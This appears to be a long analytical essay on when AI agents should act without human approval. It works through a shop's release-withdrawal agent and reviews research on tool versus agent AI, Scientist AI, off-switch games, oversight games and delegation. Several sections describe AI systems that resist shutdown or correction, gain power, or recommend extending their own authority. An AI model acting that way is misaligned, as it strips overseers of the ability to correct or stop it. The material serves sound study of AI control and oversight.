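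The savings can be large. Suppose the faulty release combines 128 small changes, one of which breaks payments. An agent that can build test versions can test the first 64 changes together, see whether the fault appears, and keep halving the group that contains it. This finds the faulty change in seven tests, while trying the changes one by one in random order would take about 64 on average.

This advantage doesn't depend on latency, because seven tests are better than 64 even when nobody is in a hurry. Delay matters only if someone has to approve every test. If each approval takes 15 minutes, seven of them take an hour and three quarters, which is a good reason to let an agent investigate without approval.

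A system can investigate freely without changing the payment service, however. Branwen uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to focus on, and an advisory system can do nearly everything on Branwen's list. AlphaGo, for example, could have learned the same way and then only suggested moves to a human player. The argument is therefore much weaker against an advisor that chooses its own tests than against a tool limited to fixed data. The exception is knowledge that comes only from intervening in the real system, but even then an advisor can learn from the interventions people make.

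Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. As Branwen notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares the best possible systems, but a designer gets whichever system the training produces. For example, permission to delete the customer database would not make the best possible agent for the shop any worse, but a trained agent might delete the database by mistake.

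### Competition to remove people

The third argument is that customers want results rather than advice. People who use a map want to reach a destination, preferably without having to drive there. Companies and armies that take humans out of the process will therefore tend to beat those that don't, and some will do so even if most would rather not. Branwen thinks this is already happening with military drones, whose human overseers are under pressure to approve actions without scrutiny.

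Competition rewards removing people because doing so saves time and labor costs. Speed matters most where the first to act takes the whole prize, as in the trading races. It matters less to the shop, because a rival that withdraws its faulty releases sooner doesn't take the shop's sales directly, though customers may leave over time. Each review also costs $50, which would tempt the shop to drop reviews even if they took no time. In a business that handles expenses claims, where an extra hour hardly matters, labor costs may be the main reason to remove people.

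Researchers also disagree about whether competition will have this effect. Branwen acknowledges that Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report, expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that AI may not need to be an agent to perform at a superhuman level, but that the pressure to reduce human oversight will probably make the most influential systems autonomous.

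Even if Branwen's prediction is right, it doesn't follow that any particular organisation should remove its reviewers. Competition can leave every competitor worse off, and a rule that binds them all can prevent this, as auctions could in the trading race. Karnofsky had already considered people who would build agents to gain power quickly. He thought they would also ignore safety research, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

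### Armstrong's argument about the best plan

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even an AI that only gives advice may push people towards building an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, which include the AI itself. Since the AI may be the most capable of those resources, the best plan for almost any goal may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might do this without being explicit, by having people consult the AI often and always follow its recommendations.

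One commenter objected that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a system can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still be to turn the system into an agent. He conceded that he had shown this only for a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalises.

At the shop, the argument for letting the agent act does not depend on a hidden motive. If the engineers ask how to reduce losses from faulty releases, "let the agent withdraw them without approval" is a sensible answer, because human approval is slow and skipping it saves $15,000 each time. Where delay costs nothing, making the AI an agent may still save labor, but the advantage is smaller. The answer also depends on the goal. If the engineers ask only about losses from faulty releases, the agent has no reason to count the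 cost of withdrawing sound ones.

Armstrong's argument gives people a reason to be careful when a system recommends extending its own authority, and to check that recommendation against evidence from other sources. It doesn't show that tools turn into agents by themselves, because a plan on a screen has no effect until someone accepts it.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, leads the best-known effort to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training methods can give an AI goals that nobody intended. An AI that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. One that learns from rewards may try to stay switched on and gain power, because both help with almost any goal. The paper calls for caution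 before anyone builds such agents, since the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is.

The *Scientist AI* proposal is based on the view that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The proposed system would have intelligence but no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions. One part would generate explanations of the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Because each question has one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, a fully trained system could not choose its answers for the effects they would have.

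A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. This matters for latency because a computer could do the check in seconds. But the guardrail would add little protection if it made the same mistakes as the agent. At the shop, for example, both might mistake a bank outage for a faulty release.

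Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They also accept that competition favours agents, but conclude that countries therefore need to coordinate.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection that an AI that can't act will lose to one that can. They would put the acting in separate code that people can inspect, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. The whole system could then search databases or run programs. The question becomes which part of the system has goals, rather than whether the system acts, and such a system may be as fast as any other agent.

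A predictor may be less capable than an agent. Training must never reward it for the consequences of its deployed answers. Developers may add those consequences to the data for a later round of training, but the predictor can't learn by acting and being rewarded for the results, a way of learning that Branwen considers especially valuable. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches at the scale of leading models.

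The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they haven't measured either for a real system. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of the surrounding code that takes actions.

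None of this is an argument against the shop's agent. According to the 2025 paper, narrow agents may be safe enough if they have limited abilities and can act only within their own field.

### Mitchell's case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object specifically to agents that write and run new code. This is the highest of the five levels they describe, and the only one they call fully autonomous. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At every level below full autonomy, developers decide which functions exist, so they can block some dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around those limits.

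"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concludes that risks to people grow as people give up control. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefers agents that leave people some control. This is a reasoned judgement based on research and product descriptions, and the paper does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. It acknowledges that supporters of full autonomy hope it would offset human error or help solve problems such as climate change.

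The levels don't correspond to whether an agent needs approval. An agent that can only restore the previous release is below the top level even if it never asks anyone. A coding agent that writes and runs a short script might be at the top level even if a person approves each run. That depends on whether "fully autonomous" means writing any new code or only code "beyond predefined constraints", and Mitchell and colleagues use both descriptions. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase differently, for an AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Anyone citing these papers against a product should first check which meaning applies.

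Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved where a mistake would be catastrophic. But the computers only gave a warning, so the example also shows that advice can be dangerous.

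### How advice causes harm

An advisory system prevents harm only if someone checks its advice and can recognise a mistake. Branwen points out that people check less as they come to trust a system. If the shop's engineers approved every proposal unread, the shop would still lose $15,000 by waiting for approval and would make as many wrong withdrawals as an agent acting alone. Even careful readers can be misled, because a persuasive summary may leave out the main drawback.

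Advice can also become wrong because people follow it. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. If a map app recommends the side road to 1,000 drivers because it is empty, and they all take it, each trip will take 30 minutes. Branwen describes such drivers as "appendages" of the map. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this effect among the basic problems with AI that only answers questions.

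Bengio et al. (2026) propose having the system predict what will happen if its answer is published. Here, sending 500 drivers down each road makes both trips take 20 minutes, so the prediction stays true. When several predictions would each come true if published, the surrounding code chooses among them under rules that people can inspect. Because that choice helps determine which prediction comes true, the advisor is then influencing the world.

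### What the market has shown

The leading commercial AI systems of 2026 act by running programs, changing files and using other companies' services. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, lists 2025 announcements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promoted agents, and attributes them to demand from users and investors. Branwen now seems to have been right about the market, and Karnofsky wrong to expect that advanced AI would mostly take the form of tools.

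This is weaker evidence for Branwen's other claims. Companies may buy agents to save labor rather than time. The same model often works both as a chatbot and as an agent, so sales of agents don't show that acting made it more intelligent. Many agents still ask for approval, and Microsoft recommends that mode for production systems. Popularity also doesn't show that agents are safe. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) cites a survey in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no published results from internal safety evaluations.

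### Questions for a designer

If a person can respond before much value is lost, delay is not a reason to let the system act. The designer should judge this by the fastest response that people could realistically manage. If an engineer at a desk noticed each proposal within a minute, approval at the shop would take 7 minutes instead of 16.

*Would a fixed rule do?* A rule can act as quickly as an agent and is easier to test, but it handles only the situations its authors foresaw. Together, these two questions suggest a starting point:

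| | People can respond in time | People can't respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable situations** | A checklist or a simple alert | A fixed rule that acts |
| **Unpredictable situations** | An AI that investigates and advises | An agent that acts within narrow limits |

*Can the task be narrowed?* The shop could let its agent read any log and run any test on a copy of the software, but let it change the live service only by restoring the previous release. If nobody can list the few actions an agent needs, that is a reason to have it only recommend actions.

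Arora and colleagues recommend that a team write down its reasons for using an agent before choosing a design. The task should have steps that nobody can specify in advance, involve messy information such as free text, and require action across several systems. People should also be able to check progress and limit any harm. The team should reject an agent if a fixed procedure already works well enough, if nobody can verify the results, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes.

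Arora and colleagues apply this test to two imagined systems. They reject an agent for reviewing software changes because the steps are predictable and a simpler use of a language model would do. They accept an agent for coordinating hospital discharges, provided that it reduces delays or medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient stays. Discharging a patient is high-stakes, but a clinician has to sign the order, so the system only advises at the most important step. The researchers developed the criteria with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested them on real projects.

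The shop can set a similar threshold by comparing its agent with a rule. Suppose a rule recognises 70% of faulty releases, withdraws them in 1 minute and never withdraws a sound one. The agent's other proposals go to an engineer, so the remaining 30% of faulty releases wait an extra 15 minutes. Averaged over all faulty releases, that delay costs $4,500 each. An agent acting alone avoids that cost but makes one wrong withdrawal for every nine right ones, which adds about $330 per faulty release. The agent is clearly cheaper. If the rule recognised 99% of faulty releases, the extra waiting would cost only $150 per faulty release, and the rule would be cheaper even after counting the reviews and the few wrong withdrawals that engineers let through.

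## Setting the point at which an agent acts without asking

An organisation must decide which actions its agent may take without approval. The decision depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, how good the reviewers are and how much the organisation loses while the agent waits for them. A short calculation can combine these four factors. Economists and AI researchers have also studied the choice with more general models, and the cases where those models fail help identify when the short calculation will fail too.

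### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. It then filled in an appointment, asked the user whether to do so, or did nothing.

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If asking is not an option, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold:

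threshold = L/(L + B)

Here L is the loss from an unwanted action and B is the benefit of a wanted one, both compared with doing nothing. If a wanted appointment does three times as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it helps less than taking a wanted one without asking. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range, between two thresholds. The assistant should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

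The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more if LookOut does nothing. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it did only part of the task, opening the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and leaving the rest to the user. The shop's agent could similarly freeze further releases while it asks whether to withdraw the current one.

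LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does this is assuming certain costs and benefits, even if they haven't worked them out. A company that requires approval for everything is also making such assumptions.

### The rule for the payment service

At the shop, doing nothing means leaving the fault for the engineers to find, which takes 60 minutes. The three options then have these costs:

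| | If the alert is right (90%) | If the alert is wrong (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Ask | $16,050 | $650 | $14,510 |
| Do nothing | $60,000 | $0 | $54,000 |

When the alert is wrong, asking costs $650 on average, because the review costs $50 and the reviewer approves one in five wrong proposals, each of which costs $3,000. Acting is by far the cheapest option.

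To turn this into a general rule, let *p* be the chance that the agent is right, *q* the catch rate, *C* the error cost, *k* the loss per minute, Δ (delta) the delay that asking adds and *r* the cost of a review. If the agent needs *t* minutes when it acts alone, the expected costs are:

acting = p·k·t + (1 − p)·C

asking = p·k·(t + Δ) + (1 − p)·(1 − q)·C + r

The agent's own *t* minutes appear in both lines and cancel out. What remains is that acting without asking is cheaper if

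(1 − p)·q·C < p·k·Δ + r.

The left side is the benefit of a review, which is the chance that the agent is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the loss this prevents. The right side is the cost of the delay plus the cost of the reviewer's time. At the shop, a review prevents an average of $240 in wrong withdrawals and costs $13,550, of which $13,500 is from delay.

The two sides are equal at the *break-even error cost*:

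C = (p·k·Δ + r)/((1 − p)·q) = $13,550/0.08 = $169,375.

Requiring approval for every withdrawal makes sense only if a wrong one costs the shop more than $169,375, which is over 56 times the shop's estimate. If the shop still requires it, either the estimate leaves something out or the policy is a mistake.

Horvitz's thresholds for the same decision are surprisingly low. The agent should do nothing if *p* is below 1.5%, ask if it is between 1.5% and 13.5%, and act if it is higher. An agent that was right about only one alert in seven should therefore still withdraw releases without asking, because a wrong withdrawal costs $3,000 and a right one saves $59,000. (If it really did interrupt sound releases that often, the engineers might stop releasing software, and the $3,000 would no longer be the whole cost.)

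Whether the agent should ask also depends on the time of day. Suppose the loss at four in the morning is only $10 a minute. The break-even error cost falls to about $2,300, which is less than the $3,000 a wrong withdrawal costs, so the agent should ask. But if the engineer on call is asleep and asking adds 45 minutes instead of 15, the break-even error cost rises to about $5,700 and the agent should act without asking.

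### A more expensive mistake

Suppose the agent can also restore the payment database from a backup. The other figures are the same, but an unnecessary restore wipes out recent orders and costs $500,000. The expected cost is $50,900 if the agent acts now and $24,450 if it asks, so it should ask. The same is true whenever *p* is between about 69% and 96%.

This depends on the reviewer's catch rate. If it falls from 80% to 20%, asking costs $54,450, more than acting ($50,900) or doing nothing ($54,000), because the shop still waits 15 minutes but the reviewer catches little. With this reviewer, asking is not the best choice at any value of *p*. When *p* is 90%, asking is cheaper than acting only if the catch rate is above about 27%, and real catch rates may well be lower than the shop's 80%.

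An agent's doubt is therefore not enough reason to ask. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a more general setting in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They define a "missed-support error" as a case where the agent acts alone when help would have materially improved the result. They look for the policy that asks least often while keeping the rate of these errors below a chosen limit, and prove that it asks when the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold. That probability depends on the helper as well as the agent.

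The method learns this threshold while the agent works. The agent asks for help whenever the estimated value of help is high enough, and occasionally at random when it isn't, to learn whether help would have been useful in those cases. A shop that lets its agent act alone could do the same by sending a small random share of alerts to an engineer.

However, the missed-support error counts every missed case equally, whether it costs $3,000 or $500,000. Kiyani and colleagues leave costs that vary from case to case for later work. If the shop's agent never asked about withdrawals, it would miss every case in which the engineer would have corrected it, so its missed-support error would be 100%, but it would still save the shop $13,310 per alert.

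### A review that doesn't pay and an action that isn't safe

The rule identifies when a review is worth its cost, but it doesn't show that an action is safe. With the 20% catch rate, acting has the lowest expected cost for a possible restore, but it carries a one in ten chance of losing $500,000. Doing nothing costs $3,100 more on average, but the loss never exceeds $60,000. If losing $500,000 would bankrupt a small company, it should pay the extra $3,100 or find a better reviewer. Expected cost is a reasonable guide only for losses the organisation can absorb and will face many times. The rule also needs an estimate of *C*, which is hard to make for an action that nobody can undo.

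It also leaves out the chance that the agent's observation goes out of date during the wait. Suppose there is a 40% chance that another engineer repairs the database during the 15-minute wait. If that happens, a proposal that was right when the agent made it is wrong by the time someone reviews it. If the reviewer still catches only 80% of wrong proposals, the outdated ones add 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $36,000, to the expected cost of asking, far more than the few thousand dollars the early repair saves. The agent can avoid most of this cost by repeating its query immediately before it acts.

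The review queue can further raise the cost of a review. When an engineer already gets eight proposals an hour, a ninth makes the others wait a combined 40 minutes longer. If all of them were alerts like this one, that delay would cost about $36,000, which the calculation for the ninth proposal leaves out.

### The off-switch game

The rule treats the agent as a source of proposals that are sometimes wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when the agent itself would want a person to decide. They are concerned that an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

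In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without asking, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, which may be negative, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting. The person allows every good action and stops every bad one, so waiting gives the same results as acting, except that every loss becomes zero. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value to a decision-maker.

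At the shop, a correct withdrawal gains $59,000 compared with doing nothing, and a wrong one loses $3,000. If the agent is right 90% of the time, acting is worth 0.9 × $59,000 − 0.1 × $3,000 = $52,800 on average. A perfect reviewer who answered instantly would raise this to $53,100. The theorem therefore holds, but deferring gains only $300, and the game doesn't include delay. Waiting fifteen minutes for the reviewer would cost 45 times that gain.

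The shop's agent also differs from the robot in that it has a good idea of what the engineers want, which is for payments to work, but can't be sure whether the release is at fault. The mathematics is the same as long as the engineers can judge this better than the agent. If they rely on the same ambiguous data as the agent, their decision gives it much less information.

The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. A robot that is certain what the action is worth should defer only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident robot would reason the same way about a competent adult.

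The model of an ordinary person's mistakes assumes that the chance of a mistake falls quickly as the stakes rise. In one version, someone who lets through 5% of proposals that would lose $3,000 lets through only 0.3% of those that would lose $6,000. This assumption is generous to reviewers, because an engineer who can't tell a bank outage from a faulty release won't get better at it just because more money is at stake.

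Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and allow any pattern of mistakes. They show that five numbers determine whether the robot should act, ask or stop: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average loss if bad, and the chances that the person correctly allows a good action and correctly stops a bad one.

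This is close to the shop's rule, except that it leaves out the costs of delay and review and includes the chance that people refuse good actions. If reviews at the shop were free and instant, they would save $240 per alert by stopping wrong withdrawals, but refusing a right one would cost $59,000. Asking would therefore stop being worthwhile if engineers refused more than about one right proposal in 220. With the 16-minute wait, refusing 10% of right proposals adds $3,960 to the cost of asking, assuming the engineers then find the fault at 60 minutes anyway.

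Later work has found other ways for the result to fail. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person and the AI each have information the other lacks. Even an AI whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person then sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, because the person might stop a good action for lack of information. Letting the two exchange more information never makes their joint outcome worse, but when the channel is limited, it can make the AI defer less often. For the shop, this suggests that a short message from the agent to the engineer is useful but doesn't guarantee the agent will still have reason to ask.

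*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who sends a robot a signal about their preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what they want. If the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty. A system that produces a single best guess about what its user wants has no reason to check that guess. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on people's ability to override AI, adds that an agent may prefer to disable the switch if it can get the same information another way. It also cites work by Carey showing that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about the person's values or rationality can resist correction even if its designers built it to be uncertain.

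The off-switch game is still useful because it shows that an agent has a reason to accept correction when it doubts its own judgement and respects that of the person correcting it. But an organisation that needs its agent to stop when told shouldn't depend on the agent correctly estimating how reliable each judgement is.

### The Oversight Game

A real agent makes many decisions in a row, and the person supervising it can't watch all of them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this situation. At each step the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. In the other three cases the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

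Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting at some step, the person can't lose by the switch. This holds under two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *potential game*, meaning that when any player changes strategy, a single shared quantity rises or falls by the same amount as that player's own result. The second is that the person gets no benefit from being asked beyond what the shared quantity includes. The second assumption could fail at the shop if engineers who are never asked get out of practice and then handle the next outage badly.

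The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same score. The theorem is then almost true by definition, since whatever helps one helps the other. Writing a score that captures what the person cares about is harder. Overman and Bayati's score deducts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing, so someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. With this score, they prove that if any completely safe strategy exists, one of the safe strategies needs the least oversight, and neither the agent nor the person can reduce oversight further on their own without giving up safety. They also prove a limit on how much the corrections can hurt the original task. If rewards count for 1% less with each step into the future, the total loss is at most 100 times the largest loss from a single correction.

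In their first experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. On those penalties alone, a check that prevents an unsafe move is worthwhile if the risk of one is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. After training, the agent reached the goal without touching the lava. The agent asked at 28% of steps, and the overseer intervened at 28%.

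The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. After training on 114 of these tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones in the other 30. However, the "human" was a language model that learned alongside the agent and was always available, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are still needed.

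The game also omits the effect of delay, which matters most for the shop. The agent loses a fixed number of points for asking, however long the answer takes, and the game pauses until it arrives. Nobody can stop the agent if it wrongly decides to play. Overman and Bayati ruled out intervention to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily, but their guarantees therefore depend on the agent having learned correctly when to ask.

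### Delegating or listening to advice

Economists have studied a similar choice faced by a manager whose expert knows more than the manager but wants something slightly different. The manager can let the expert decide, or can listen to the expert and then decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegating is better as long as the difference between what they want is not too large compared with the manager's uncertainty.

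Suppose, for example, that the shop needs between 0 and 100 servers tomorrow, with every number equally likely. An expert knows the right number but always wants 10 more. The loss from an error is the square of its size. If the expert decides, the error is always 10 and the loss is 100.

If the expert only advises, the manager will suspect any exact figure of being inflated. The expert can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 30. The manager then chooses 15 or 65, the middle of each range. An expert who knows that the right number is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to lie. The average loss is 308, three times as much as with delegation, because much of what the expert knows never reaches the manager.

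If the expert wants 30 more servers than are needed, delegating gives a loss of 900. The expert's advice is no longer credible, so a manager who keeps the decision ignores it and picks 50. The average loss is then 833, so it is better not to delegate.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the manager worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who needs consent has a reason to propose what the manager will accept instead of what the expert believes is best, so adding an approval step can make decisions worse. However, Dessein's model assumes that the expert knows the truth. An AI agent can be mistaken, which gives a veto a value that the model leaves out, so the result does not justify removing approval from agents in general.

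The loss from advising also depends on the kind of decision. Whether to withdraw a release is a yes-or-no decision, so there is no exact figure to distort. If the engineer would follow the agent's recommendation anyway, advising leads to the same decision as acting and only adds delay. If the engineer knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the bank has just phoned about an outage, advising has the advantage.

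Who passes on the advice also matters. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a senior official between the expert and the minister who decides. If the official's bias is opposite to the expert's, having the official filter the reports can make the expert more honest, and for some degrees of conflict the minister then does better by taking advice than by delegating. Someone might try this with two AI systems, but they would need to know the biases of both.

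Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that models like Dessein's assume the manager knows the expert's bias, which is unrealistic for an AI. In their model, the person is unsure about the agent's values, its accuracy and its *reach*, meaning the actions available to it. They prove that delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the person would agree with the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and values. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, so an agent with somewhat different values may still be worth using if it is accurate enough in that area.

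Greater reach can raise or lower the point at which an agent should act without asking, because an agent that can do more also faces different decisions. Once the shop's agent can restore the database, it will face cases in which a mistake costs $500,000, and its record with withdrawals is weak evidence of how well it will handle them.

### Errors that come in clusters

The shop's rule treats each alert as a separate event with the same 90% chance of being right. In practice, one mistake can lead to another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that failed to read a script because it used the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later in the same session, it reported that a setup step was missing after it had looked at code that contained it.

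Yan and colleagues model such errors with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. They first compared models that included past errors with similar models that did not. The models with past errors predicted later errors better, both in recorded coding sessions and in a second set of agents' task runs. The evidence from the coding sessions is weak because the test set contained only 52 errors in 78 sessions and the labels were provisional.

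They then trained a policy in simulation that decides when a person should take over and when the agent should resume. It did better overall than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. When the agent started in control, the policy gave the person control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few further errors, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% if the triggering was 1.5 times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline had a similarly large effect, cutting the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. These percentages are too sensitive to small changes in the assumptions to be copied into a policy.

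At the shop, a bank outage could set off several wrong alerts in a row. If an action has an error cost of $100,000, the agent should take it without asking only if *p* is above 84%. Suppose *p* is normally 90%, falls to 60% after a wrong alert, and then recovers, with the gap to 90% halving every 30 minutes. It takes about 70 minutes for *p* to get back above 84%, and the agent should ask until then.

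This works only if someone notices the first error quickly. If the shop takes 70 minutes to discover it, the agent will have acted alone the whole time it should have been asking. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every error immediately, but say that delayed detection could let errors accumulate and make steady supervision more valuable. Their model also controls only the probability of a handover in each period, so a takeover happens after a random wait. Anything urgent would need a separate emergency stop.

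### When the agent is less reliable than it seems

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and agents don't always judge their own reliability well. Suppose the shop believes its agent is right 90% of the time but the true figure is 60%. For withdrawing a release, acting then costs $1,800, asking $9,890 and doing nothing $36,000. Acting is still the cheapest, so the shop chooses correctly despite its mistake about *p*. But the break-even error cost is about $28,300 at the true figure, compared with $169,375 at the believed one. If an error cost an amount between the two, the shop would let the agent act when asking would be cheaper.

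| Error cost | Choice if *p* seems to be 90% | What that choice costs if *p* is 60% | Best choice if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Act | $1,800 | Act, $1,800 |
| $100,000 | Act | $40,600 | Ask, $17,650 |
| $500,000 | Ask | $49,650 | Do nothing, $36,000 |

At the middle error cost, overconfidence wastes $22,950 per alert, more than underconfidence does. If the agent is right 90% of the time but the shop believes it is right 60% of the time, the agent asks when it should act and the shop loses $5,550.

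An underconfident agent can still be a good delegate. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. The agent gives rain a 60% chance on days when it is certain to rain and 40% on days when it is certain not to. If the bet costs 55 cents, the person alone would refuse it, while the agent accepts only on the rainy days. At 90 cents the agent wrongly refuses on rainy days, but so would the person. Although the agent's percentages are wrong, letting it choose doesn't make the expected result worse at any price.

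A good early record is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that is right only 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten alerts right. If an agent gets 90 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. That range is well above the 13.5% threshold for withdrawing releases, but it doesn't show whether the agent meets the threshold for an action that requires 84%.

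Average accuracy can also hide useful differences between alerts. Suppose three quarters of the alerts are always right and the rest are right 60% of the time, which makes 90% overall. With an error cost of $100,000, acting on every alert costs an average of $10,900. If the agent can tell the two kinds apart, acts on the reliable ones and asks about the rest, the average falls to about $5,200. The shop should therefore record the agent's stated confidence with every alert and check how often the agent was right at each level before setting a threshold based on confidence.

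## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The break-even rule depends on the error cost, which depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. An action is *reversible* if whoever took it can fully restore the earlier state. If they can't, *compensation* may be possible, which means taking a second action, such as issuing a refund, that offsets the effect of the first without restoring the earlier state.

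Reversibility is separate from severity. If the shop's agent switches off the checkout page by mistake, the shop loses money every minute, but an engineer can switch the page back on. If the agent emails one customer's address to a stranger, the harm is probably small, but nobody can make the stranger forget it. Noticing the outage twice as fast halves the loss, while noticing the email sooner changes very little. Good monitoring therefore makes it safer to let an agent take reversible actions, even severe ones, but any check on an irreversible action has to happen before the agent acts.

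### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting before an irreversible step has extra value if the decision-maker will learn more in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

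Suppose the shop's agent proposes deleting an old copy of the payment records. Storing it costs $1,000 a month, and the shop will need it for two months at most. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for it next month, and not having it then would cost the shop $15,000. The shop will know by the end of this month whether the auditor wants it.

| Choice | No request (90%) | Request (10%) | Expected gain |
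|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $2,000 | −$13,000 | $500 |
| Keep for both months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $1,000 | $0 | $900 |

Waiting is better than deleting the copy now, because the shop can still delete it next month but can't bring it back once it's deleted. Someone who compares only deleting and keeping would miss this and delete it now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If the shop keeps the copy this month, the *option value* of being able to decide later is

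E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]),

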